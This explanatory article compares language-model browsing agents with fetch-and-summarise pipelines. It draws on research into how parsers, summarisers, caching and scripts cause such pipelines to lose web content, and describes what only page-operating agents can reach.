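# Browsing agents and retrieval-and-summary pipelines: what a language model gains by operating live web pages

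## What are the two ways for a language model to use the web?

A large language model relies on patterns it learned from text during training and on the text it receives when it is used. The training material ends at some date and has gaps, so developers connect models to the web, mainly in two ways. A *browsing agent* is a language model that operates a real web browser. It receives the current page, chooses one action, such as clicking a link or typing in a box, then receives the result and chooses again. In a *retrieval-and-summary pipeline*, the model sends a query or an address to a tool, which returns search results, extracted text or a summary, so the model never operates the page itself.

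Browsing agents and retrieval-and-summary pipelines can both find out who the father of the princes in the Tower was, but only a browsing agent can fill in a form or press a button to get an answer.

### How a page loads

When a person follows a link, the browser looks up the site's numerical address, opens a connection to the server and requests the page. The server usually replies with a file written in HTML, the web's markup language. According to *Populating the page*, an explainer on MDN, a reference site for web developers, the first chunk to arrive is usually about 14 kilobytes, and the browser starts processing it without waiting for the rest. The browser turns the markup into the DOM (document object model), a tree that contains every heading, paragraph, link and button. It also fetches the images, style sheets and scripts referenced in the markup, works out where each visible element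 goes, and draws the page on the screen.

A script can add elements to the DOM, delete them or rewrite their text, while the page loads or later, when the user clicks something. The screen shows the current DOM, which may differ a good deal from the HTML file the server sent. Kansas State University's *The Document Object Model*, a textbook chapter, has students edit the DOM by hand in Chrome's developer tools. The page changes as they edit, but refreshing it erases the changes because the browser rebuilds the DOM from the HTML.

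A page's *static content* is present after one load, without any action by the user. Its *dynamic content* appears only when scripts run or somebody acts, such as the products left after applying a filter or the comments behind a "load more" button. A program that only downloads the HTML gets just the page's starting state.

The browser also maintains an accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the DOM that lists the page's text and controls for screen readers. The browser updates this tree together with the DOM, and many browsing agents read it. However, the tree does not show whether the page is ready for use. In an example from MDN, a large script on a slow connection leaves the user looking at a page that seems complete but does not yet respond.

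### Tokens, the context window and the loop

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model's *context window* is the most tokens it can take in at one call. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a research agent on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens because some of its example searches ran to more than 100 tool calls. Even a window of that size fills up if every page is added in full and kept there. Much of the engineering in both designs is meant to keep page text from taking up the space needed for everything else.

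Li and colleagues write that most research agents follow a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model reasons in words, takes an action, reads what comes back (the *observation*), and reasons again. At step $t$, the model picks its next action $a_t$ based on the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far. Yao and colleagues expanded the set of possible actions to include free text. This text, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or bring back an observation, but it joins the context and so affects the next action.

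"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested a loop that alternates written thoughts with actions, using PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, and a small Wikipedia tool. The tool had three commands: one returned the first five sentences of an article, another found the next sentence containing a given string, and the third ended the task with an answer. The loop scored 27.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need at least two Wikipedia passages. The score is by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer after light normalisation. Acting without written thoughts scored 25.7%, and reasoning without lookups did slightly better than either, at 29.4%.

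The loop did not score higher on that test, but it failed in different ways. In a sample that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the loop's. In 23% of the loop's failures, a search had returned nothing useful. The model also sometimes kept repeating the same thought and action. The scores are from 2022, but the method inherently depends on what the searches return.

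Browsing agents and retrieval-and-summary pipelines both run this loop. They differ in the actions on offer and in what fills the observation.

### A retrieval-and-summary pipeline, step by step

In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline around QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. When the model lacks information it needs while reasoning in text, it writes a search query between two special markers. Software monitoring the output then pauses the model, sends the query to Bing and takes the top ten results. Jina Reader, an online service, fetches the pages and returns their content. It acts as a *parser*, a tool that converts HTML into plain or lightly formatted text using fixed rules or a small model.

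Ten pages is a lot of text to insert in the middle of an argument, so the same model first condenses the documents in a separate call. It receives the documents, the query and the reasoning so far, then writes an analysis of the documents followed by a short statement of what they contribute. Only the short statement is added to the main reasoning. The model then continues without direct access to the documents, so any fact missing from the statement is lost unless the model searches again.

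Li and colleagues give two reasons for this stage: long, repetitive documents interrupt the line of reasoning, and models trained heavily on reasoning have lost some of their ability to read long texts. The measured benefit is modest. On 198 PhD-level science questions, Search-o1 got 63.6% right, about four questions more than a version in which the model read snippets and opened full documents itself (61.6%). Across four sets of multi-step questions, the average advantage was about two points.

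The more common arrangement has two separate tools. In *WebDancer*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a search tool that returns ten titles with snippets, and a "visit" tool that takes a web address and a stated goal. A second model, the *summariser*, reads the page and returns a piece of evidence and a summary relevant to that goal. This is called *goal-conditioned extraction*. The summariser was Qwen-2.5-72B, which is larger than any of the models trained to do the searching, but it was not given the whole task.

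One of their published examples shows this handover. The question asks for the zip codes of places where the US Geological Survey had recorded the fish from *Finding Nemo* as a non-native species before 2020. The agent searched, picked the Survey's page on the clown anemonefish, and visited it with the goal of identifying *states* where the fish had turned up. The summariser replied that the page had a table recording one fish, collected in July 2018 at Fred Howard Park in Pinellas County, Florida. The agent then looked up the park's zip code in a second search. This worked partly by luck, because the agent had requested less detail than the question needed. A stricter summariser could have answered "Florida" and left out the park, and the agent couldn't see the table to notice the omission.

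Pairs of tools like these have become a convention. *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026) adopts its search and visit tools from earlier work. Its agent can send several queries at once or visit several addresses, each with its own goal. The agent in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) has a search tool that returns five Google results by default and a crawler that also requires a goal with every address.

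Some systems leave the summariser out. *Search-R1* (2025) trains a model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to query a search engine over a stored collection of passages. The retrieved passages go straight into the model's reasoning. There is no live page to click on or for a parser to convert to plain text. The complaint that a summariser stands between the model and the web therefore applies to WebDancer but not to Search-R1, though critics of pipelines sometimes group the two together.

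### A browsing agent, step by step

A browsing agent needs a browser that software can control. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a typical arrangement in which Playwright, a library for automating browsers, controls Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. The user types instructions in a chat window, and the agent acts in the browser beside it.

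The usual set of actions comes from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which provides working copies of four kinds of website (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system) and defines what an agent can do on them. *BrowserAgent* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same list and adds an explicit command for finishing.

| Group | Actions | What they do |
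|---|---|---|
| Page | click, hover, type, press, scroll | Operate an element, send a key combination, or move up and down the page |
| Tab | new tab, focus tab, close tab | Keep several pages open and switch between them |
| Address | go to, back, forward | Load a given address or move through the browsing history |
| Completion | stop | End the task with an answer, or with "N/A" if it looks impossible |

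Each cycle of the loop, or *step*, begins with an observation. In WebArena, this consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the tab in use. Designers can supply the content as HTML, as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree. Every element in the tree has a number, so the model can choose an element from a list without having to describe where it is. An "Add to Cart" button might be element 1582, and the model presses it by writing "click" and that number. Agents that work from screenshots can give screen coordinates instead.

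The model writes its reasoning and a single action. Playwright carries out the action in the browser, any scripts attached to the element run, the DOM changes, and the software reads a new observation. If the designers limit the observation to what fits on a screen, the model has to scroll to see more. The cycle repeats until the model issues the stop command or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

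A model that can operate a page may still not see all of it. An accessibility tree includes only part of the DOM, and Yu and colleagues simplify theirs further by merging neighbouring pieces of text. Operating a page and reading it unfiltered are separate abilities, and some systems have only one of them. In *WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an "explorer" module clicks links and buttons, then passes a concise result to the main line of reasoning, which reads that result instead of the full page. OpenResearcher's tools can open a document's full text and find an exact phrase in it. Its developers call them browser tools, but they work on 15 million stored documents and can't operate buttons on a live page.

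A real browser may also run without access to the live web. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own sites so that every agent would see the same pages, without unannounced changes or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. A score on these sites measures how well an agent operates pages, but not how it would handle a site that changes overnight or blocks it.

### One question, both ways

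An appendix to BrowserAgent includes a full record of an agent answering "Who was the father of the princes in the tower?" The agent used a browser to read an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2022.

The first observation is Wikipedia's start page, reduced to a list of a search box numbered 331, a few links and a button. The model picks search as the quickest route and issues a command to type "Princes in the Tower" into element 331 and press Enter. The second observation shows 25 of a supposed 40,000 results. The article on the princes is link 1459, listed at 8,257 words. The next result is a hotel in Yokohama with "Prince" in its name. The model clicks 1459 and saves a short note that this article probably has the answer.

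In the third observation, the article is open. Its links split the sentence containing the answer into pieces: text saying that the two brothers were the only sons of "King", a link reading "Edward IV", the word "and", and a link reading "Elizabeth Woodville". The model joins the pieces and issues the stop command with the answer "King Edward IV".

Exact match marks this correct answer as wrong because the reference answer was "Edward IV of England". Yu and colleagues use the example to show this problem, and they also had other language models judge the answers.

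Given the same question, the main model in WebDancer would plausibly start by searching for something like "father of the Princes in the Tower" and receive ten titles with snippets. One snippet may well name Edward IV, in which case the model could answer at once. To confirm the answer, it would call the visit tool with the address of the Wikipedia article and the goal "identify the father of the princes". The tool would fetch the article and extract the text, and the summariser would read some 8,000 words and return the sentence about the two brothers with a line naming their father. The main model would then answer "Edward IV".

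For this question, the browser reaches nothing that a plain download would miss, because the sentence is static content. The two methods also take about the same number of turns. They differ in how much of the page the main model has when it answers. The browsing agent has part of the article, including a mention of the boys' mother and a link to the younger brother, while the pipeline's main model has only a sentence or two that another model selected. If the user next asked about the mother, the pipeline would have to visit the page again with a new goal, unless the summary happened to mention her.

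### From WebGPT to browser training

Among well-known systems, the browsing design came first. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow a numbered link, scroll, find a phrase, go back, and quote a passage for later use. After browsing, it wrote its answer from the question and the passages it had quoted. It learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

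WebGPT moved around the web like a browsing agent, but the pages it read had been heavily processed. Mozilla's Readability.js simplified the HTML, a second program converted it to text, and images were replaced by their written descriptions. The model also could not fill in a site's forms, because it had no command for typing into a page.

After that, researchers used browser control mainly to test models. On WebArena, released in 2023, the best agent at the time used GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. BrowserGym followed in 2024. Open research agents, which appeared in quick succession in 2025, mostly used search-and-fetch tools. Search-o1, in January, prompted an existing model to search, with no further training. Search-R1, in March, and WebDancer, in May, trained their models to search. Many of these projects aimed to reproduce commercial products,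 especially the "deep research" features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

Speed was one reason for preferring search-and-fetch. Yu and colleagues reported that earlier browser set-ups completed one or two tasks a minute, far too slow to produce training data in quantity. They raised that to more than 50 a minute by running 64 browsers in parallel on a single 32-core machine, which made it practical to train a model to click and scroll. By then, the WebDancer paper had listed browser functions among the tools to be added. Search-and-fetch is still in use, however. *Search More, Think Less*, from February 2026, gives its agent a search engine and a summarising crawler, but no browser to operate.

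## What does a fetch-and-summarise pipeline miss?

A retrieval-and-summary pipeline can lose a fact during search, download, parsing or summarising, and the main model often gets no sign that anything is missing. Some services also truncate long pages or answer from outdated cached copies.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured several of these losses in commercial services. They set up two websites whose pages contained codes that no model could guess. If an answer contained a code, the service must have read that part of the page. The server logs showed whether the service had downloaded the page for that question or used a stored copy. Between September and November 2026, the researchers ran these tests on the programming interfaces (APIs) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, using gpt-5-mini, claude-sonnet-5 and grok-4.3. Google's fetch tool behaved too erratically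 on the two sites for the full set of tests, so its results come mostly from public pages. A researcher also typed questions into ten consumer apps, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

The results come from particular fetch tools, tested over two months on new domains with simple text pages. Anthropic changed how it handled one caching instruction halfway through the study. Still, most of the missing text is lost before the model reads anything, so a stronger model using the same fetch tool would not recover it.

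### Pages that never arrive

The pages a pipeline can read depend first on its search engine. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.4 on the same 100 hard questions with three different search services, Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. It got 25, 25 and 26 right, but not the same ones each time, and it answered 44 questions correctly in at least one run.

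The agent then has to decide whether to open a page. In 45 of the 300 runs, the search snippets did not support the right answer and the agent did not try to open any page. It answered correctly in one of those 45 runs. Of its 360 attempts to open a page, 28 failed.

A pipeline misses some pages because the site refuses to serve them or the service refuses to fetch them. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list what automated visitors may read. In Chen and colleagues' logs, only Anthropic's fetcher requested this file, and it reused its copy for about an hour before checking again. According to OpenAI's documentation, the rules may not apply because a person, not a crawler, starts the fetch. xAI's fetcher is hard for a site to recognise because it presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from 7,774 addresses in total. A robots.txt ban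 therefore doesn't keep a page out of OpenAI's or xAI's answers.

A page that is briefly down can also be missing from one service's answer and present in another's, because their fetchers handle server errors differently. After an error, Anthropic's normally did not retry, while OpenAI's sent three to eight requests. xAI's sent several in parallel whether or not there was an error. When the server specified a ten-second wait before retrying, none of the three waited and then tried again.

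A fetch can fail even when the site allows it. Chen and colleagues also tested 90 busy public homepages whose robots.txt files allowed all the fetchers. The share of answers reporting that the service could not read the page ranged from 13% for OpenAI to 46% for xAI. Anthropic's tool returned no copy of 21% of the pages, mostly because the tool itself refused the site.

### Formats and scripts

A service may also download a file and then discard it. OpenAI's fetcher retrieved test documents in all eight formats, but the answers used only HTML, plain text, JSON and PDF. For Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files, the service reported an unsupported type. It relied on the file's label, accepting a page labelled as HTML or plain text but rejecting the same bytes labelled as Markdown, XML or CSV. Anthropic's and xAI's services read all eight formats. OpenAI's rejection of Markdown is odd, since many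 parsers produce Markdown because it suits language models.

For the comparison with browsing agents, the script tests matter more. Each test page carried five codes. One was always in ordinary HTML, as a control. The other four appeared in one of these forms:

| Where the other four codes were | Did a browser display them? | Did OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI return them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HTML paragraphs | Yes | Yes, all three |
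| Scrambled inside a script on the page | Yes | No |
| Scrambled inside a separate script file | Yes | No |
| In a data block that a script copies into the page | Yes | No |
| In JSON-LD, a machine-readable description of the page | No | No |

None of the services requested the separate script file, so the fetchers apparently ran no scripts. But the codes in the data block and the JSON-LD were readable in the HTML that the server sent. Chen and colleagues infer that the fetchers delete everything inside script tags before the model sees the page, as HTML-to-text tools commonly do. A newer version of Anthropic's tool, which lets the model write code to filter a page, did not recover the codes either.

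Running a page's scripts would therefore have recovered the codes in three of the four failed versions. A browser doesn't display JSON-LD, so an agent that works from the screen would miss it too. About 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked contain JSON-LD, though it often repeats information displayed on the page.

How much a pipeline misses this way depends on how many sites deliver their main text through scripts. The best figures are old and come from *Breaking Bad* (2023), which crawled 6,384 pages and judged that 43% very likely worked completely with JavaScript, the language of web scripts, switched off. It judged that more than 67% were likely to be usable in their main section. Some of the remaining third may still have all their text, because a broken element can be a button or a menu. These figures suggest that a plain download would get something useful from most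 pages, but might not from a sizeable minority.

Some news sites now load their content with scripts. CNN.com's front page has done so since April 2015, according to *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023), a study of web archives. The server first sends a skeleton page, and scripts then request the stories and add them. Ordinary archiving software collected the skeleton and the stories at different times. The study found almost 15,000 archived copies from April 2015 to July 2016 in which the two were more than two days apart.

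### What the parser drops

After the HTML arrives, the parser has to separate the content from the menus, adverts and footers. Many rule-based parsers classify each block by how much text it contains, how much of that text is links, and which tags surround it, according to an overview in *Dripper* (2025). Such rules work best on articles. A table of numbers has short cells and hardly any sentences, so the parser can misclassify it as clutter.

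Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tessera*, measured how much of the evidence for answers a parser loses on English Wikipedia. They took 5,883 questions whose source page supported the answer and had a grader model quote the supporting fragments. They then searched for those fragments in the output of Trafilatura, a widely used open-source parser. It had lost 1% of the quoted paragraph fragments, but 16% of the table cells, 40% of the figure captions and 44% of the table captions. Of the table cells they found word for word, 31% were in a stored passage without the table's column headings.

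One question was who produced *Willy Wonka and the Chocolate Factory*. The article's information box lists Stan Margulies and David L. Wolper. The parser kept the label "Produced by" but dropped the names, and the model answered "Mel Stuart", the film's director.

Wikipedia is tidier than much of the web, and results elsewhere are more mixed. On *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of several page types, Trafilatura recovered 69.5% of the required snippets. Resiliparse recovered 74.5% but kept much more clutter. Goose3 kept the least clutter but missed half of the required text. In *AICC* (2025), Trafilatura scored 0.636 out of 1 for overlap with the correct text, and 0.551 on pages with tables. The paper's own parser, which uses a model to decide what to keep, scored 0.818 and 0.769 respectively. In the worst case reported in *PACE* (2026), Trafilatura recovered none of the financial tables from one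 site, where an extractor adapted to the publisher scored 0.919.

Whether a pipeline loses tables depends largely on which parser the developer picked and the kind of page. In one comparison in *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), the parser jusText removed both tables from a page of mutual fund data, while Trafilatura kept them and formatted them as Markdown.

The extraction method can be a poor choice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PIXELRAG*, had GPT-4.1 grade seven extraction methods on 50 Wikipedia pages. None scored above 4.38 out of 10 for tables. Jina Reader, which fetches pages for Search-o1 and for the agent in *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation*, came last overall with 2.3. Its completeness score of 1.84 is low enough to suggest a fault in the set-up, so the result may not apply to those agents.

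Skipping the parser and giving the model HTML can lower accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% with plain text to 59.8% with HTML, using the same retrieval method. The tags made the input 3.8 times as long and used up space that could have held evidence. Hua and colleagues instead went back to the HTML to rebuild each table row with its column headings, section and page title. Where extraction or division into passages had broken the evidence, this raised accuracy from 60.8% to 82.3%. Even before the rebuild, the model often answered these questions correctly without the full evidence, probably from other passages or from memory.

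Wang and colleagues replaced page text with screenshots, which raised accuracy on SimpleQA to 78.8%. They attributed 36.6% of the text pipeline's failures to the parser, 55.2% to answers ranked too low in the search results, and 8.2% to the model misreading what it received. They blamed the parser whenever none of the top 100 passages contained the answer, so its share may include answers that survived parsing but ranked below the top 100. The advantage of screenshots also came mostly from ranking. When Hua and colleagues added a second model to reorder the results of both pipelines, screenshots scored 0.4 points lower than text on one question set and at most 2.6 points higher on the other two.

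### Cuts for length

Text that gets through the parser may still be cut if the page is too long. xAI's service downloaded whole pages of one and two megabytes, but its answers contained only the codes from the first half megabyte, with no warning to the user. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services returned every code up to two megabytes. The limit mainly affects long documents, since the median homepage that Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes.

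Many pipelines divide pages into passages and give the model only a few. In Hua and colleagues' trace, the model received three passages per question. Those passages included the quoted evidence for 59.5% of the questions. For another 16.5%, the pipeline had stored the evidence word for word but did not give it to the model.

To measure the effect of missing evidence, the researchers took 715 questions for which a single stored passage held all the evidence but the model had not received it. When they replaced the third passage given to the model with that one, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 78.5%. Using a different passage from the same page changed accuracy by only 2.1 points. Quadrupling the amount of text added only about two points across all the questions, so the pipeline was mostly finding the right page but delivering the wrong part of it.

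The same thing happens to agents on the live web. In *Needle in the Web* (2025), which tests whether agents can find specific pages, Search-R1 received passages instead of whole pages. Sometimes the correct page appeared in its search results but not in its answer.

### What the summariser drops or changes

A summariser can read the whole parsed page, so it doesn't drop text unread, but it has to judge what matters. The prompt in *Search More, Think Less* instructs the summariser to ignore "unrelated or tangential content" without omitting important details. The summariser must return its reasons, excerpts close to the original wording, and a short summary. It judges importance against a goal that the main model wrote before seeing the page, and that goal can be too loose, as WebDancer's was in the non-native fish example.

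Summaries can also be wrong about what they do include. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open research systems that pass text from one model to another. They sampled sentences at each stage and had a judge model check them against the material that the stage had received. The results for the search stage varied widely:

| System and output | Sentences or snippets with a mistake |
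|---|---|
| MS-Agent, summaries of one document | 0.9% |
| AI-Q, snippets from one document | 3.8% |
| MS-Agent, snippets from one document | 6.4% |
| TrajectoryKit, summaries of one document | 14.9% |
| AI-Q, summaries of all documents found for a query | 62.0% |

Condensing one page at a time seems fairly safe, at least with a capable model. TrajectoryKit, which did worst at it, runs on a much smaller model than the main models of the other two. Merging several pages is far riskier, though the 62% includes true sentences with missing or incomplete citations as well as invented facts. The samples were small, with 110 to 192 items in each row, all from 20 research tasks. In a separate check on 50 sentences, the automatic verdict matched the human one for 76% of them.

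These figures don't count omissions. A summary would get a perfect score if every sentence in it were true, even if it left out the one table row that mattered. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of such omissions. A search agent trained to summarise pages itself scored about two points higher on average than the same agent with an external summariser, and a larger external model did no better than a smaller one. The developers suggest that training taught the agent to write summaries suited to its own needs, which would fit the idea that external summarisers leave out things the agent could have used.

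### Old copies and remembered failures

A page can pass through every stage intact and still be out of date. Chen and colleagues asked a service about a page, changed the page, and asked again for a code that existed only in the new version. They also repaired pages that had returned an error and checked whether the service detected the repair. Outside their own sites, they used eight public addresses, each returning a number that only rises, such as the length of a blockchain. They asked each service for the current value every 45 minutes for about three days.

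| Service | Old answers after a page changed | Old error reports after a repair | Typical lag on live counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 30 minutes | At least 25 minutes | About 1 hour |
| Anthropic | A day or more | Up to 11 hours, the whole test | About 11 hours |
| xAI | A day or more | The whole test for "not found" errors; little delay for two others | About 8 hours |
| Google | Not tested | Not tested | Near zero |

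An eleven-hour-old copy of a page can make an answer about a share price or a breaking news story wrong, though it is good enough for a question about the princes in the Tower. Nothing in the answer shows the user how old the copy is. Anthropic's API does report the retrieval time to developers, and the newest version of its fetch tool lets them request a fresh copy.

Some services also shared stored pages between customers. A user asking about a page for the first time could therefore receive a copy fetched hours earlier for someone else. All three APIs did this in every completed trial. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between accounts every time, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again.

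Site owners can do little about this. A server can send a Cache-Control instruction that sets how long others may reuse a copy. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings, and none of them changed how OpenAI or xAI behaved. Anthropic also ignored the instruction until mid-October 2026, when its fetcher began downloading a fresh copy of pages marked "no-store" for each question. It was less consistent on the public web, where most of its answers about one of the public counters, also marked "no-store", came from a copy more than ten days old.

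Even when the server log showed that OpenAI's service had just downloaded the new version of a page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still described the old one. The researchers guess that the tool answers from its existing copy and uses the download to refresh that copy for the next question. If so, a person may have to ask twice to get the correct answer.

### Evidence that arrives and goes unused

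A model can answer wrongly even when the pipeline has given it the right information. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, separates failures to retrieve information from errors in putting it together, such as misreporting a price from the correct product page. Only the retrieval failures are evidence that the pipeline's fetching, parsing or summarising lost something.

Selvam and Ghosh used simple text matching to count how often their agent answered wrongly even though the text of the right answer appeared somewhere in what it had retrieved. The counts were 57 with Brave, 56 with Tavily and 53 with Firecrawl. They seem to show that most failures came from failing to use retrieved information, but text can match on a page that doesn't answer the question. For example, one question asks how many times Blake Shelton won as a coach on the American version of *The Voice* between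 2015 and 2023. The right answer is 5, a character that appears on almost any web page.

A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, also decided whether each search result supported the right answer. By this stricter test, the snippets were sufficient for 30 questions with Brave, 16 with Tavily and 16 with Firecrawl. The agent got 16, 8 and 8 of those wrong, respectively. Pages it opened supplied the evidence for a few more questions. Even if it got all of these wrong, it had seen adequate evidence for at most 19 of its 75 wrong answers with Brave, 16 of 75 with Tavily and 11 of 74 with Firecrawl.

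By that measure, at least three-quarters of the failures were access failures. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the judge assessed each document separately and so missed evidence spread over several. With Brave, the agent answered at least eight questions correctly even though the judge found no single document sufficient.

The agent got the Shelton question wrong because it failed to use evidence it already had. One snippet listed his five winning seasons in the period, and others repeated his career total of nine. The agent answered nine without opening any page. No evidence was missing that a better parser or a real browser could have supplied.

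## What can an agent reach only by operating the page?

An agent has to operate a page when the information it needs appears only after someone types, clicks or changes a setting. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent called NestBrowse. The paper divides web information into static content, which a single page load provides, and dynamic content, which appears only when scripts run or someone acts.

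Search and fetch tools reach only static content, because they load each page once and can't click anything on it. NestBrowse adds two actions to the usual search and visit tools: "click" for clickable elements and "fill" for typing into a field. Li and colleagues call this set of four tools functionally complete.

Their dynamic category combines two kinds of page. Some fill in their text as soon as their scripts run, so they need a browser but nobody has to operate it. Others fill it in only after a person acts, and only these require an agent that operates the page. The commercial fetchers that ran no scripts would miss both kinds, but a pipeline could recover the first by loading each page in a browser before extracting the text, as NestBrowse's own visit tool does.

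### What appears only after an action

*CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, lists 64 types of action and 56 types of things to perceive, based mainly on Ant Design, a library of ready-made interface parts. The actions include opening nested menus, jumping to a numbered page, stepping through a wizard and hovering over a card to reveal more information. NestBrowse has no hover action, so its four tools are not strictly complete.

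Some results appear only after the user fills in a form. In *HyWe*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make a pirate-themed reward chart for a boy called Leo, using a chart builder on a website. Scripts draw the builder, so an agent with only search and page-reading tools received a description mentioning 15 designs and 40 behaviours. It spent 26 steps on searches, third-party reviews and archived copies of the page, then described the builder instead of using it. An agent trained to use both search tools and a browser found the builder by searching, then used 17 browser actions to enter the name, select the theme, tick two behaviours and generate the chart.

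Filters and sorting determine which part of a database a page shows. A shop's cheapest kettle may be on the ninth page of results until someone sorts them by price. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SGR-Bench*, study a demanding version of this problem, which they call state-gated retrieval. Let $V(W,s)$ be what website $W$ shows when its controls are in state $s$. The evidence for an answer $a$, written $E(a)$, is not visible in the default state $s_0$. The agent has to find a series of settings $s_1, \dots, s_k$ such that

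$$E(a) \subseteq \bigcup_{t=1}^{k} V(W, s_t),$$

which means that the views it opens along the way must together contain all the evidence. What one view shows may determine the next setting.

The benchmark has 100 tasks on public databases, covering subjects such as environmental monitoring, regulation and official statistics. The best system, using GPT-5.5, had an F1 score (which penalises both wrong and missing entries) of 66.2% for individual table entries but 43.4% for complete rows. In a manual check of 156 failed runs, the main error in 64.7% was a search scope that had drifted or a criterion that didn't match the question. An agent that makes this kind of error can copy a real figure from the right website but for the wrong year or population.

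SGR-Bench tested search products and command-line agents but not purpose-built browser agents, so its scores don't measure how much clicking would have helped. In its tests, agents designed for search still obtained a good deal of filtered data.

Web pages often load long lists in parts. In a run recorded in *WARC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from archived web pages, an agent looking for bag purchases considered searching for a filter or a "view all" button, then clicked through to page 3. A "load more" button can add entries without changing the page's address, so a fetch tool that requests the address again gets only the first part of the list.

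Tabs and collapsed panels hide text until somebody opens them. In one task from *WebRetriever* (2026), the agent has to find places in Washington where vaccines are available, and it must click "Show more" and then "COVID-19" to see the information. But some sites send a closed panel's text with the original HTML and keep it off the screen. A plain download of such a page includes the text, though an agent working from screenshots still has to open the panel. An agent can't tell from a panel's appearance whether its content is static or dynamic.

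Reaching some data takes a series of choices. *Sodium* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher studying grandparents in Italy who needs household figures for 1998 to 2016. On the national statistics institute's data portal, the researcher chooses from 20 categories, then 10 subcategories, then 22 datasets. The portal gives household data both in thousands and as rates per 100 households. The researcher also needs data from surveys of different years and from Italian life tables.

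A page can also contain a working tool. In one published run, NestBrowse used an online calculator to do a numerical calculation required by a question from GAIA, a set of test questions for general AI assistants. A fetch tool could have returned the text on the calculator page, but not the result of a new calculation. Li and colleagues call this use of web pages "meta tool-use", because every tool on the web becomes available to an agent that can operate pages.

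The calculator run is one chosen example, and a pipeline that could run code would not have needed the web page. Operating the page matters more when the tool depends on data or rules that only the site has. Cai and colleagues mention configuring a product and reading the resulting price, which no general calculator could supply.

Finally, some content is behind a login, such as a person's order history or a members-only forum. A fetch service that isn't logged in to the user's account typically gets the login page, but an agent working in the user's own browser can use a session the user has already opened. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent can interact with a computer in any way a person can. Its evidence includes agents' scores on WebArena, which had reached 71.6% by January 2026, close to the human level. But WebArena's sites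 are self-hosted, and no company is trying to keep agents out of them. Hu and colleagues excluded pages that require a login, and Cai and colleagues' agents did not create accounts, so neither study measures how much agents gain from reaching content behind a login.

### Charts, maps and other things an agent has to see

An agent that can click to open a chart or map may still be unable to read it. NestBrowse works only with text, but many charts and maps are images, or pixels that a script draws on a canvas. The DOM contains the canvas as one element, without separate entries for the bars, labels or streets drawn on it. Unless the site also supplies the information as text, the agent needs a screenshot.

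*WARC-Bench* deliberately includes canvas-based pages, complicated date-pickers and pop-up windows, and reports that these remain difficult even for models built to operate screens. One of Cai and colleagues' tasks is to find the Bible verse beginning "Blessed are the poor in spirit" and play its American Sign Language video. A search agent quickly found the verse but could not play the video. To understand the signing, an agent would also need to see the frames.

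Some pages require an agent to both see and operate them. For example, if a chart shows an exact figure only when the pointer rests on a bar, the agent has to see where the bar is, move the pointer there and read the label that appears.

### Following links without a full browser

A link contains an address, so a program can follow it by downloading the next page. A filter or a "load more" button often changes the current page without giving the program a new address to download. Researchers use "click" for both, which makes some systems sound more like browsing agents than they are.

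In *WebWalker*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that only follows links. At each step, an "explorer" model receives the page as Markdown and a list of clickable items with their addresses. Beautiful Soup, a library for reading HTML, extracts this list. The explorer chooses an address, and a second model, the "critic", saves any useful information and decides whether there is enough to answer the question. The explorer can take at most 15 steps.

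Wu and colleagues also created WebWalkerQA, a test for this kind of search with 680 questions in Chinese and English. The questions are based on more than 1,373 pages from the official websites of conferences, organisations, university departments and games. The researchers followed links down from each home page, had GPT-4o write questions about what they found, and had human annotators correct the results. Half the questions can be answered from one page, two to four levels into the site, and the other half require two pages. One question is where and when MRS will hold its 2025 autumn meeting. Since the researchers reached all the pages through links, an agent should not need to set a filter or fill in a form to answer any question.

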